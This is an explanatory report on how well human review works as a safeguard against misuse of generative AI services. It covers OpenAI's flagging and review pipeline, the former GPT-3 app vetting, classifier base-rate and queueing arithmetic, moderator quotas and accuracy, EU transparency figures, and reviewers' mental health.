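# The limits of human review as a safeguard against misuse of generative AI

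## What a human review gate is and how a case reaches it

Companies that run generative AI services forbid some uses of them, such as planning violence, committing fraud or making sexual images of children. To enforce these rules, they use automated systems to flag requests and accounts that look suspicious, and employees or contractors read some of the flagged material and decide what to do about it. A review gate is a point in this process where a person decides whether a request, an account or a user may proceed.

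Outsiders can't easily tell how well these gates work as the number of users grows. AI companies publish their rules, possible penalties and some counts, but little about how often their reviewers are right. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, plans a Community Safety Report for 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). For now, most measurements of human reviewers come from social media moderation, psychology and other screening work. The review process is easier to see because OpenAI has described its own in enough detail to follow a request through it.

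### From a user's message to a reviewer

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the fullest account of how a case reaches human review. As a first safeguard, OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could help someone commit violence, while still answering neutral questions about history, news or prevention. The model refuses without human involvement, before the user receives any of the requested material.

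Classifiers, automated systems that score how likely a case is to involve misuse, come next. Some block a reply outright, while others attach a flag, which marks the case as possible misuse and leaves the decision for later. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its blocking sometimes failed, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe the content was. OpenAI also raises flags with reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in steps), with blocklists, and with hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of files already known to be illegal. Its classifiers check text, images and audio in real time, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025).

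User reports are the other source of flags. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, published under the EU's law on online services, staff review the report, sometimes conclude that the content broke a different rule from the one the sender chose, and close the report if they find no violation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also uses both automated detection and user reports, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

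It is less clear how well the report route works. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, opened an account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin and submitted 20 reports of harmful ChatGPT content through OpenAI's EU form. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of them (CCDH, *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*). The test was small, and the lack of a response does not prove that nobody read the reports, since OpenAI promises to tell people about any enforcement only "as appropriate".

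Reviewers cannot judge conversations that no system brings to them, so they also depend on what the company has decided to look for. While some users were losing touch with reality in their conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The company was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

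### What the reviewer sees and can do

A reviewer decides on a case, which may be one message, a whole conversation or an account's history. The choice can change the verdict, because a message that looks harmless alone may look different beside twenty others. OpenAI gives its trained reviewers the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, lower its priority, find a violation or escalate it for closer examination. OpenAI investigates in depth only a limited subset of cases that point to serious real-world harm, and it refers a few of those to the police.

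According to OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, the July 2026 version of its moderation page, the company can warn a user, limit or close an account, stop the user from sharing particular content, or restrict access to a custom chatbot the user built. After a ban, it may also close the same person's other accounts and try to detect new ones. Some outcomes involve third parties. Reviewers help decide whether to alert the parents of a teenager who shows signs of acute distress. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* records 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child exploitation reports.

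OpenAI's descriptions differ on whether a person reviews every flag. According to the April 2026 description, trained staff assess an account or conversation when a system flags it, but according to the July moderation page, the team "may review" flagged content. The second wording is safer to rely on. Neither document gives the share of flags that a person reviews.

For some business customers, that share is close to zero by design. OpenAI offers them Zero Data Retention, under which it keeps neither prompts nor responses once a request is processed. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an extension in which automated systems look for misuse across related interactions and send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI can still act on the alert, but its staff cannot read the interactions behind it. The exception is images that a system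 flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI retains for manual review because the law requires it to report them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic instead required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention for its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which leaves records that a reviewer could read.

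Many of the people who read ChatGPT conversations do not review them for misuse. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts. The contractors summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and criticise several possible replies. They see no username, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's past requests. Their ratings influence how ChatGPT will answer in future but do not decide whether anyone keeps an account, so Project Lily is not a review gate. An instruction guide does tell the contractors to escalate tasks with potential safety concerns, so a case of misuse could reach the safety staff incidentally.

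### Four designs

A company can place the human decision at four points, and the placement determines whether a reviewer can prevent an output or only limit further use.

The strictest arrangement holds a request until a person approves it. This can prevent a harmful output, but every user has to wait for the review. OpenAI's account of ChatGPT includes no such step. When a ChatGPT reply is stopped before it appears, either the model has refused or a classifier has blocked it. Human approval suits narrower products better. When OpenAI first sold access to its models in 2020, it listed keeping "a human in the loop" among the constraints that could make a developer's application safer.

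Chatbot companies mostly review conversations and accounts afterwards, when the user already has the answer or the refusal. The reviewer can only block the user's later requests, and how much that helps depends heavily on the kind of misuse. A ban comes too late to stop someone who needed a single answer and got it, but it can hinder someone who runs a fraud for weeks or plans an attack over many conversations, because that person still needs the service.

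A company can also vet a user or an application once, before granting access. Rejecting an applicant prevents every output the applicant would have obtained through that access. After approving an applicant, the company relies on its other safeguards to prevent misuse.

Appeals begin after the company has acted and a user objects. A successful appeal restores access, so the appeal gate can reverse wrongful penalties but cannot prevent misuse. A mistaken decision can also let a misuser back in. In May 2026 OpenAI took appeals by email or through its support service, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*; by late July it had a dedicated form. Customers with Zero Data Retention may choose to share their content when they appeal, and the appeal can then be the first time anyone at OpenAI reads that content.

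### OpenAI's reviews of GPT-3 applications

OpenAI once ran two vetting gates and gave up both. In June 2020 it began to offer its language model GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets other companies build the model into their own products. The first gate applied to developers, who joined a waiting list and could experiment with the model only after OpenAI had vetted them manually, according to ITPro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available*. The second applied to finished products, which had to pass a mandatory review before going live.

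Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported the proposed use, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the developer would deal with misuse, and who the end users were. Open-endedness counted heavily because OpenAI considered products that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt especially easy to misuse. It preferred products with content filters, restricted topics or length limits. On the request form, OpenAI asked for a video of no more than two minutes per feature, with at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input, so that reviewers could see how the product handled such input. Developers typically heard back within two business days. In *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a staff member told the user jkane that the review's main purpose was safety and that the team tried to give feedback on rejected requests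 so that developers could amend their products.

The reviewer who approved an application had seen a form and a few minutes of video, and that one decision covered a large amount of text. By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, and the model was generating 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). If 300 applications had produced all of it, the average would have been about 15 million words a day per application.

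OpenAI removed its review gates in stages. In November 2021 it abolished the waiting list, citing progress with its safeguards, but continued to review applications before launch (OpenAI, 2021). *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), published a few months later, reports that OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways it had not anticipated or had not expected to be so common. The company had prepared for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had capped the length of outputs because it feared long misleading articles, but a pilot study then found that such caps had little effect on rule violations. This is a problem for any check done once and in advance, because the reviewer can only ask about dangers the company has already thought of.

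At some point OpenAI also introduced a lighter registration form and told developers they could launch after submitting it, without waiting for an answer, so the form did not vet applications before launch. On 1 March 2023 the company ended pre-launch review. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* attributes the change to better automated monitoring. In TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, a spokesperson also said that "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved during the vetting process". From then on, OpenAI would monitor the traffic of live applications and investigate problematic ones. TechCrunch added that the change reduced the review staff's workload and let the company admit more developers at a time when it was under pressure to make a profit.

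The high approval rate is weak evidence, because an effective gate could produce one too. Most applications may have been harmless, but developers could also revise a rejected product and try again, and the prospect of a review may have deterred some bad proposals. The rate also doesn't show how many harmful applications the reviewers approved. OpenAI certainly gave up the power to stop a product before its first output. The replacement for the gate also needs help from developers. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that they send an identifier for each end user, so that the company can trace misuse to one person and is less likely to disrupt everyone else's access.

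### Four measures of a gate

A claim that monitoring has "improved" could mean that it catches more misuse or that it bothers fewer innocent people. We can distinguish these with four quantities. As a made-up example, suppose a classifier checks 1,000 cases, 20 of which are real misuse.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

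The base rate is the share of all cases that are real misuse, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The hit rate is the share of real misuse that the classifier catches, 18 of 20, or 90%; the remaining 10% is the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real misuse, 18 of 67, or about 27%.

Readers often take a hit rate of 90% to mean that nine flags in ten are right. In the table nearly three flags in four are wrong, because harmless cases outnumber misuse so heavily that even 5% of them is a larger group than all the misuse together. With base rate *b*, hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*,

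precision = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If misuse were ten times rarer and the classifier exactly as good, precision would fall to about 3.5%.

All four numbers depend on which cases are counted. A reviewer who reads only flagged cases sees a base rate of 27%, compared with 2% among all cases. If that reviewer recognises 15 of the 18 real cases in the queue, the reviewer's hit rate is 83%. The combined hit rate of the classifier and the reviewer is lower, at 75% (15 of 20), because two real cases were never flagged and so never reached the reviewer.

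Published figures rarely fill in the whole table. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, from November 2026, introduced a classifier for abuse images and gave results from outside companies. At fal, human reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags, which is a measure of precision. Another company evaluated the classifier on drawings and animations that sexualise children and found that it detected 90% of cases, which is a hit rate. These two figures can't be combined because the tests used different material, and neither is a false-alarm rate. A third company found that one flagged case in four led to a ban, but that number depends on the company's penalties as well as the accuracy of the flags.

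Microsoft tracks precision and recall (the hit rate) for the filters on its Bing search engine, and has human reviewers oversee the figures. Like fal in its test, Microsoft measures its filters against human judgement. If fal's reviewers wrongly confirmed some flags or wrongly rejected others, the 72% already reflects those mistakes.

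## Flagged volume, reviewer capacity and queues

The number of reviewers a company needs depends on how many items its classifiers flag, which can be far larger than the amount of misuse. Precision alone doesn't determine the workload, because a service with ten times the traffic and equally precise flags has ten times as much to read.

### How many flags a classifier produces

The bottom half of the precision formula is the share of all cases that a classifier flags: the misuse it catches plus the harmless cases it wrongly marks. With base rate *b*, hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f* as before, a service that handles *N* cases a day therefore produces

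flags = *N* × (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Users of a hypothetical chatbot send a billion messages a day, of which one in 100,000 is misuse. A classifier that flags 90% of misuse and 0.1% of harmless messages would catch 9,000 of the 10,000 misuse messages, but it would also flag 999,990 harmless ones. Reviewers would receive about 1,009,000 flagged messages a day, of which about 0.9% would be misuse, so they would read about 112 messages for every real case.

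The number of reviewers the company needs depends on how long they spend on each case. Someone who reads 1,500 cases in an eight-hour shift has 19 seconds for each, with no breaks, and at that pace the company needs about 673 reviewers a day. If a case takes five minutes, one person can read 96 in a shift, and the company needs about 10,500 reviewers a day. If staff work five days in seven, the company has to employ about 940 people at the faster pace or 14,700 at the slower one, before any allowance for holidays and sickness.

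A classifier with a tenth of the false alarms and the same hit rate changes the result dramatically:

| Hypothetical service, per day | False-alarm rate 0.1% | False-alarm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Real misuse flagged | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 999,990 | 99,999 |
| Total flags | 1,008,990 | 108,999 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| Reviewers at 1,500 cases a shift | 673 | 73 |
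| Reviewers at five minutes a case | 10,510 | 1,135 |

Even with the better classifier, more than nine in ten flags are false alarms. The improvement requires a classifier that distinguishes misuse from harmless messages more accurately. Raising the old classifier's flagging threshold would also reduce false alarms, but the classifier would usually miss some of the misuse it now catches.

When misuse is this rare, the number of flags is roughly *N* × *f*, and the amount of misuse hardly affects it. If misuse doubled, the first classifier would produce 9,000 more flags, an increase of less than 1%. If misuse stopped, reviewers would still receive a million flags a day. A company therefore can't tell from the length of its queue whether misuse is rising or falling, and someone has to read the cases to find out.

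If traffic doubles and the classifier stays the same, the number of flags doubles, and so does the number of reviewers the company needs. To manage with the same staff, it has to halve the false-alarm rate each time traffic doubles. The classifier still saves a great deal of reading. At 1,500 messages a shift, a company that wanted people to read all billion messages would need about 667,000 reviewers at work every day.

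### How real services compare

The traffic in this example is modest for a large chatbot. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation by the Observer newspaper also published by the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds journalism. If each user sent only nine messages a week, the total would exceed a billion a day.

OpenAI's estimates from that time concern users in distress, which is not misuse, but they show how many people a rare category can contain. The company said that 560,000 weekly users, or 0.07%, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) cites another 2025 OpenAI estimate, that 0.15% of users have suicide-related conversations in any given week, which is 1.2 million people out of 800 million users. Reading one conversation from each of them every week,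 at five minutes per conversation, would require almost 1,800 reviewers at work every day.

A company creates more review work when it starts looking for a new category of harm, even if its users behave as before. According to Khaleej Times, OpenAI did not see how widespread disturbing conversations were until it searched for signs of distress. A short review queue can therefore mean that a company is looking for few kinds of harm.

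The estimate for psychosis and mania may also be far off. A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.07% would flag 560,000 of 800 million users even if none of them had symptoms. OpenAI may have corrected for false alarms, but it had not disclosed its detection method, and it warned that its estimates "may significantly change as we learn more".

Social media companies have faced volumes like these for longer. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for the spring of 2023, when it had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. A reviewer who read 1,500 posts a shift for 21 shifts would read 31,500, less than 1% of that share. Facebook therefore had to leave nearly all posts to its automated systems, even though it had more reviewers than the hypothetical chatbot would need at five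 minutes a case.

Conversations can take much longer to read than posts. NPR obtained a record, nearly 1,800 pages long, of the months of exchanges a young woman had with ChatGPT before her death. At a minute a page, a reviewer would need about 30 hours, or almost four shifts, to read it all. A reviewer might read a single flagged message from it in 19 seconds, but would learn almost nothing about the person who wrote it.

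Besides applying the formula, a company has to decide what counts as a case. If the million flagged messages came from 300,000 accounts and the company reviewed each account once, it would have only 300,000 cases, but each would take longer. Grouping flags by account saves time when several flags concern the same activity, because the reviewer has to learn the background only once, but it saves very little when most accounts have a single false alarm.

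### Why cases wait even when there are enough reviewers

A company that has enough reviewers for an average day can still have a long queue. Utilisation is the amount of arriving review work divided by the amount reviewers can do in the same time. If 700 people can read 1,050,000 cases a day and 1,009,000 arrive, utilisation is 96%, which leaves 4% of capacity spare. But cases arrive irregularly, and some take much longer than others. Reviewers can't use idle time from a quiet hour in a busy one, so a queue forms during the busy hour and then shrinks slowly.

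The simplest model has one reviewer, who reads cases in the order they arrive. Cases arrive independently at an average rate *λ*. Reading times follow an exponential distribution with average *s*, in which short times are common and very long ones are rare. Utilisation *ρ* is then *λs*. Let *W* be the average time from a case's arrival to the reviewer's decision.

A new case finds on average *L* cases ahead of it. Each needs *s* more on average, including the one the reviewer has already started, which is a peculiarity of the exponential distribution. The new case then needs *s* itself, so *W* = (*L* + 1)*s*. In any stable queue, the average number of cases present is the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays, a result known as Little's law. Here that means *L* = *λW*. Substituting this into the first equation gives *W* = *ρW* + *s*, and therefore

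*W* = *s* / (1 − *ρ*).

A case spends an average of 5 reading times in the system at 80% utilisation, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. If a reading takes five minutes, these averages are 25 minutes, 100 minutes and more than eight hours. A reviewer at 99% utilisation does only about a quarter more work than one at 80%, but the average case takes 20 times as long. In this model, about one case in twenty takes more than three times as long as the average.

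Pooling reviewers helps a great deal. When a hundred people share one queue, a difficult case occupies one of them while the others continue, and the next case goes to whoever becomes free first. The standard extension of the model to several reviewers gives these average times from arrival to decision, in multiples of the reading time:

| Utilisation | 1 reviewer | 10 reviewers sharing a queue | 100 reviewers sharing a queue |
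|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 20 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 100 | 10.6 | 1.9 |

A large team can thus keep its reviewers busy nearly all the time without much delay, provided that any of them can take any case. In practice they often can't, because a reviewer has to understand the language of a conversation and some kinds of misuse require specialist knowledge. OpenAI (2026), for example, described its investigator Albert Zhang as focusing on misuse by threat actors in China. A case that only a few specialists can judge may wait while dozens of their colleagues are idle.

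If a company divides 100 reviewers at 95% utilisation into ten separate teams of ten, the average time a case spends waiting and being reviewed rises from 1.1 reading times to 2.7, even though the number of reviewers and their speed stay the same. Lykouris and Weng raise a similar objection to keeping a separate queue for every type of post. They show mathematically that a system can group posts that take about the same time to review and still schedule the work efficiently. Grouping posts this way doesn't solve the problem of language or expertise, because two cases that take equally long may need different reviewers.

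A large pool is also less protection against a surge that lasts all day, because every reviewer is busy at once. Suppose the 700 reviewers at 96% utilisation get 30% more flags one day, perhaps because of a news event or someone deliberately flooding the queue. They end the day about 262,000 cases behind. They can normally clear only about 41,000 extra cases a day, so they need more than six days to catch up. A small change in the classifier could do more lasting harm. If its false-alarm rate rose from 0.10% to 0.11%, flags would reach 1,109,000 a day and utilisation would pass 105%.

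Above 100%, the formula for *W* no longer applies because the queue never reaches a stable length. The backlog grows each day by the number of cases that arrive beyond what reviewers can read. With 600 reviewers at 1,500 cases a shift, the hypothetical company can read 900,000 cases a day, so it falls behind by about 109,000 a day. After 30 days it has 3.3 million unread cases, and a new case waits more than three and a half days if reviewers take them in order of arrival. If the company then raises the team to 700, which would have been enough from the start, clearing the backlog takes another 80 days.

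### What an overloaded service can do

A company that can't hire quickly or improve its classifier has to delay cases, leave some unread, flag fewer or read each one faster. If the hypothetical service has only 300 reviewers, they can read 450,000 of the 1,009,000 cases that arrive each day.

If the provider keeps every flagged case and reviews them in order, the backlog grows by 559,000 cases a day. After a week, a new case waits almost nine days, and the wait grows by about nine more days each week. A ban that late may still disrupt a long-running fraud, but it cannot stop an attack that happens three days after the flag.

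Lykouris and Weng model this kind of loss by giving each post a limited lifetime, during which people view it. A harmful post does damage for as long as it stays up, so later reviews prevent less harm, and reviews after the post's lifetime prevent none. A chatbot user usually has the reply before the review begins, so the review can prevent harm only while the user still needs further help.

The company could instead discard the cases it has no time for. If it discarded them at random, reviewers would read about 45% of the flags and see about 4,000 of the 9,000 real cases. The classifier and the reviewers would then catch at most 40% of all misuse, compared with 90% if reviewers read every flag and made no mistakes. There would be no backlog, so anyone who looked only at waiting times would think the gate was working well.

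Raising the flagging threshold usually loses fewer real cases than dropping flags at random, because it removes the messages the classifier scores as least suspicious. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.04% and the hit rate to 70%. The classifier then produces about 407,000 flags a day, which 300 people can read, and 7,000 of them are real. That is 3,000 more than under random dropping, although the advantage depends on how well the classifier's scores separate misuse from harmless messages. Reviewers would never see a misuser whose messages reliably receive low scores.

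The higher threshold also raises precision, a common statistic, from 0.9% to 1.7%, while the share of misuse that reaches a person falls from 90% to 70%. A company that published only its precision could report an improvement when it had become less able to catch misuse. To notice the loss, it would have to check some of the messages that the classifier did not flag.

Finally, reviewers could work faster. To read all 1,009,000 cases, each of the 300 would have to decide more than 3,300 a shift, or one every eight and a half seconds. The company could then truthfully say that a person had reviewed every flag, but the reviewers would have little time to read the surrounding conversation and might dismiss real cases or ban innocent users.

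These measures can also affect the classifier. Companies train their automated systems on reviewers' verdicts, and Lykouris and Weng point out that a congested queue delays those verdicts. Posts that nobody reviews produce none. An overloaded team that drops cases or judges them carelessly could therefore slow the classifier's improvement, leaving the team with more false alarms to review.

The pressure also varies from hour to hour, and Lykouris and Weng criticise the fixed thresholds that platforms typically use, under which a system removes posts with very high scores, keeps those with very low scores and sends the rest to human reviewers. In busy periods too many posts are sent for review and they have to wait, while in quiet periods reviewers have spare time and the system makes mistakes they could have caught. Lykouris and Weng propose admitting a post for review only when the expected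 benefit outweighs the delay it causes to other posts. They estimate that delay from the number of posts already waiting.

In simulations, this approach performed substantially better than methods that ignored congestion. But the model assumes that reviewers always recognise whether a post is harmful, so it accounts for the effects of delay but not for mistakes by tired or hurried reviewers.

### OpenAI's review team

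Some evidence suggests that OpenAI has had too few reviewers for its queue. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content.

If a team can't keep up month after month, its utilisation is above 100%. "Tiny" and "millions" are too vague to show how far above, but a rough calculation suggests how easily this could happen. An assumed team of ten, each reading 1,500 messages a shift, would need 67 shifts to read one million. At five minutes a message, they would need more than 1,000 shifts, or about four years of working days. A team could do much better by grouping messages from the same account or starting with the most serious.

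The title suggests that the main problem was delay, since people read the most disturbing chats but too late to help. More reviewers would shorten such a delay, but they wouldn't find chats that no classifier had flagged.

The account is also only partly about misuse. Disturbing chats can come from people in danger as well as from people who threaten others, and the same staff may have to read both. When someone is in crisis, responding a few hours sooner can matter more than judging the case perfectly. A fraud investigator might reasonably prefer to wait for more evidence of what the user is doing. If reviewers take both kinds of case from one queue in order of arrival, a person in crisis has to wait behind any fraud cases that came in earlier.

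## How fast moderators work and how often they err

Some social media moderators in India decide 1,500 cases in an eight-hour shift, with 15 to 20 seconds for each, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). They described this workload to Tania Chatterjee, a doctoral student at the University of Queensland and the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi. It matches the faster of the two paces in the staffing calculations above. At 15 seconds each, 1,500 cases take six and a quarter hours, which leaves time for breaks, but at 20 seconds each they take longer than the shift.

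*To let content be or not be* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025) draws on in-depth interviews with 16 moderators and observation of moderators at work via screen sharing. It examines how moderators reach decisions and shows how mistakes come about, but the sample is small and the study can't give an error rate.

### Quotas and the quickest action

Gupta, Thomas and Chatterjee (2025), in *Hard labour conditions of online moderators*, describe a moderator working on audio for an Indian platform who could remove a post or end a live stream in two steps but needed four to de-rank something (make it less visible). She skipped the items she was supposed to de-rank, so impersonations and similar content often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them. On some platforms, moderators instead removed content altogether because that was faster than de-ranking it. Time pressure can therefore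 make a team too lenient or too harsh, depending on which shortcut the software offers.

Software also influenced moderators' decisions. A supervisor told another moderator to remove every word highlighted in yellow from a profile, and the researchers watched her delete flagged words without considering the context. The tools that build the queue often separate an item from the surrounding conversation, so a moderator may have no context to consider. Over time, moderators reduce long guidelines to a short list of clear violations they can remember. Chatterjee and colleagues call the resulting decisions "plausibility driven rather than consistency driven".

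Workers with insecure jobs have little reason to slow down. Freelance moderators in one work group received a message that anyone who couldn't meet the targets should leave. Better tools might relieve some of the pressure. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), 25 experienced Snapchat moderators each judged 2,400 text posts under three conditions, and they worked faster when the system gave a structured explanation of why a post might break the rules.

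Former YouTube moderators described lower quotas of 100 to 300 items a day, with an expected error rate of 2% to 5%, according to Gizmodo's *YouTube moderators reportedly review up to 300 pieces of content every day*. At those rates, a moderator could make 2 to 15 wrong decisions a day and still meet the standard. The Independent's *Former YouTube content moderator sues site* adds that many moderators allegedly exceeded a four-hour daily limit on viewing content. A moderator who reviewed 300 items in four hours would have an average of 48 seconds for each. These figures come from a lawsuit and were not tested at trial, because YouTube agreed to settle for $4.3 million, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube will pay $4.3 million to settle content moderator's lawsuit* (2022).

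Quotas elsewhere vary just as much. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2024) cites daily targets of 100 to 1,000 items. Moderators on one platform had 15 seconds for each of 900 videos, those on another had 55 seconds per ticket, and dating-app moderators had 100 seconds per profile. Some of the variation must come from the material, since a profile contains more to check than a comment. It would therefore be a mistake to treat 1,500 a shift as the normal speed of human review.

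### What an accuracy target measures

The Indian moderators also had to be at least 95% accurate, which at 1,500 items a shift still allows 75 mistakes. Spence, DeMarco and Martellozzo explain in *Invisible workers, hidden dangers* that accuracy here means agreement with a manager or another quality assessor. A moderator who reads a rule correctly can therefore lose marks if the assessor misreads it, and the score doesn't count errors that both of them make.

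Rulebooks also change often, sometimes without warning, so a decision that follows last week's version may count as an error. Outsourcing also means that many moderators have to decide whether something is offensive in a language or culture that isn't their own. The moderators in India, for example, judged content from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East.

When misuse is rare, a reviewer can also meet an accuracy target without catching any of it. In the hypothetical queue described earlier, about 0.9% of flagged messages were real misuse, so a reviewer who dismissed every flagged message without reading it would be right 99.1% of the time, above a 95% target. A company can detect this only if it separately measures the share of real misuse that reviewers catch, or gives real cases extra weight when choosing which decisions to check.

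### Moderator numbers and error rates in EU reports

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to publish moderation figures twice a year. The first reports using a common template were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). The DSA reports are the best public source on how many people moderate content and in which languages.

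TikTok's *DSA Transparency Report October to December 2023* lists 6,287 people moderating EU content, of whom 2,334 covered English, 837 German, 7 Estonian and none Irish or Maltese. Euronews (2024) reported that the total rose slightly to 6,354 in the first half of 2024, but the Estonian team shrank to six. Six people working 40 hours each cover 240 hours in a 168-hour week, so on average fewer than two of them are at work at any moment. Content in a small language can therefore wait a long time for review even when the total number of moderators is large.

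In the first half of 2026, TikTok had 3,738 EU moderators for 189 million monthly users, according to Social Media Today, or about one for every 50,600 users. Automated systems made 94.1% of removals without human review, compared with about half of the removals under TikTok's main content rules in late 2023.

The reports also contain error figures for automated systems, but not for moderators. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the figures that eight platforms reported for the second half of 2025.

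| Automated moderation, as reported | Accuracy | Precision | Recall (hit rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's systems missed nearly half of the violations, yet their accuracy still rounded to 100%. When a platform counts millions of harmless posts left alone as correct decisions, it can miss many violations with almost no effect on its accuracy. A reviewer who dismissed everything would appear accurate for the same reason.

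TikTok's three figures are consistent only if harmless posts that it correctly left alone made up about 1% of the cases, so it must have counted differently. Snapchat's figures can't all describe one set of cases under the usual definitions, because precision of 94% and recall of 95% imply an accuracy of at least 89.6%. Trujillo and colleagues found many other inconsistencies and advise caution when comparing platforms. For example, X reported that nearly all the decisions it sent to the EU's public database were made without automation, although it had apparently made them almost instantly.

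TikTok's reported error rates depend heavily on definitions. TikTok's *DSA Transparency report September 2023* counted videos and ads reinstated after an appeal as errors, which gave a rate of about 6%. The next report counted overturned decisions across a broader range of automated actions, and the rate was 1.4%. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025. Under the new template, the figure for the next six months was 91.8%. It is much more likely that TikTok changed what it counted than that its systems suddenly became ten times worse.

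### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

There is no published error rate for human moderators, and the results of appeals are a poor substitute. Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users appealed over two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026). But appealed decisions are not a random sample, because someone who knows they broke the rules may not bother to appeal, and someone who was wrongly punished may not know how or may give up. The 30% could therefore be far above or below the share of all decisions that were wrong. Machines also made many of the decisions, so even an accurate error rate for the whole system wouldn't be the error rate of its human reviewers.

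The error rate also depends on the denominator. In the last quarter of 2023, uploaders filed 1,588,819 appeals with TikTok, which reinstated content or access 945,095 times. Those reinstatements equal 59% of the appeals but only about 7% of the roughly 13 million items TikTok removed that quarter. TikTok warns against both comparisons because some appeals and their outcomes fall in different quarters.

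Independent appeals are subject to another kind of selection. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body, overturned the platform's decision in 59% of the 2,907 cases in which it could review the content (*Transparency Report*, 2026). In another 7,378 cases, the platform didn't supply the content, and the centre decided for the user by default. Including those defaults would raise the overturn rate to 88%, but most of the overturned decisions would then reflect missing content rather than moderators' mistakes. Hughes, who heads the centre, told Courthouse News that many of the failures seemed to come from weak review of context and limited language expertise.

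Appeals can still reveal a minimum number of mistakes. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, all of whom work at Meta, start from the fact that a platform that reverses its own removal on the same evidence has admitted an error. If *R* is the number of reversals and *ε* the share of them that were not real admissions, for example because the platform restored a post out of goodwill, then the number of wrongful removals is at least

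(1 − *ε*) × *R*.

In one example, a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, removes a million items, and later reverses 47,000 of those removals. It has missed its target even if a third of the reversals were not real admissions of error, because the remaining 31,000 or so still exceed the 30,000 allowed. Genuine reversals give a minimum for the number of wrong removals regardless of who chose to appeal, though that minimum will be low if few people do.

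The method requires the platform to match each reversal with the original removal, which TikTok's quarterly totals don't allow, and to set a target in advance, which the DSA doesn't require. It also works in one direction only, because a platform with few reversals may be accurate, or its users may have given up on appealing. Agarwal and colleagues present the method as theory and do not test it on real data.

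### Distress and turnover

Moderators' work can make them ill. A review by Gonzalez and Matias describes reports of anxiety, depression, nightmares, insomnia, panic attacks and intrusive images. Some reviewers of child abuse material became hypervigilant around children or avoided them. Others grew more cynical, and the change sometimes lasted after they left the job.

Nobody knows how common these problems are among moderators. Gonzalez and Matias identified 1,673 potentially relevant papers and examined 143 that tested psychological measures in related occupations, such as social work, nursing and emergency response. They found 12 measures that researchers could adapt to study content reviewers, but serious gaps in the evidence that such measures work in the countries where much of the reviewing takes place. One analysis they cite found secondary traumatic stress, a reaction to other people's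 trauma, in 45% of those working with refugees and other displaced people. Unlike most moderators, these workers meet the people whose suffering they hear about, so the rate among moderators may differ.

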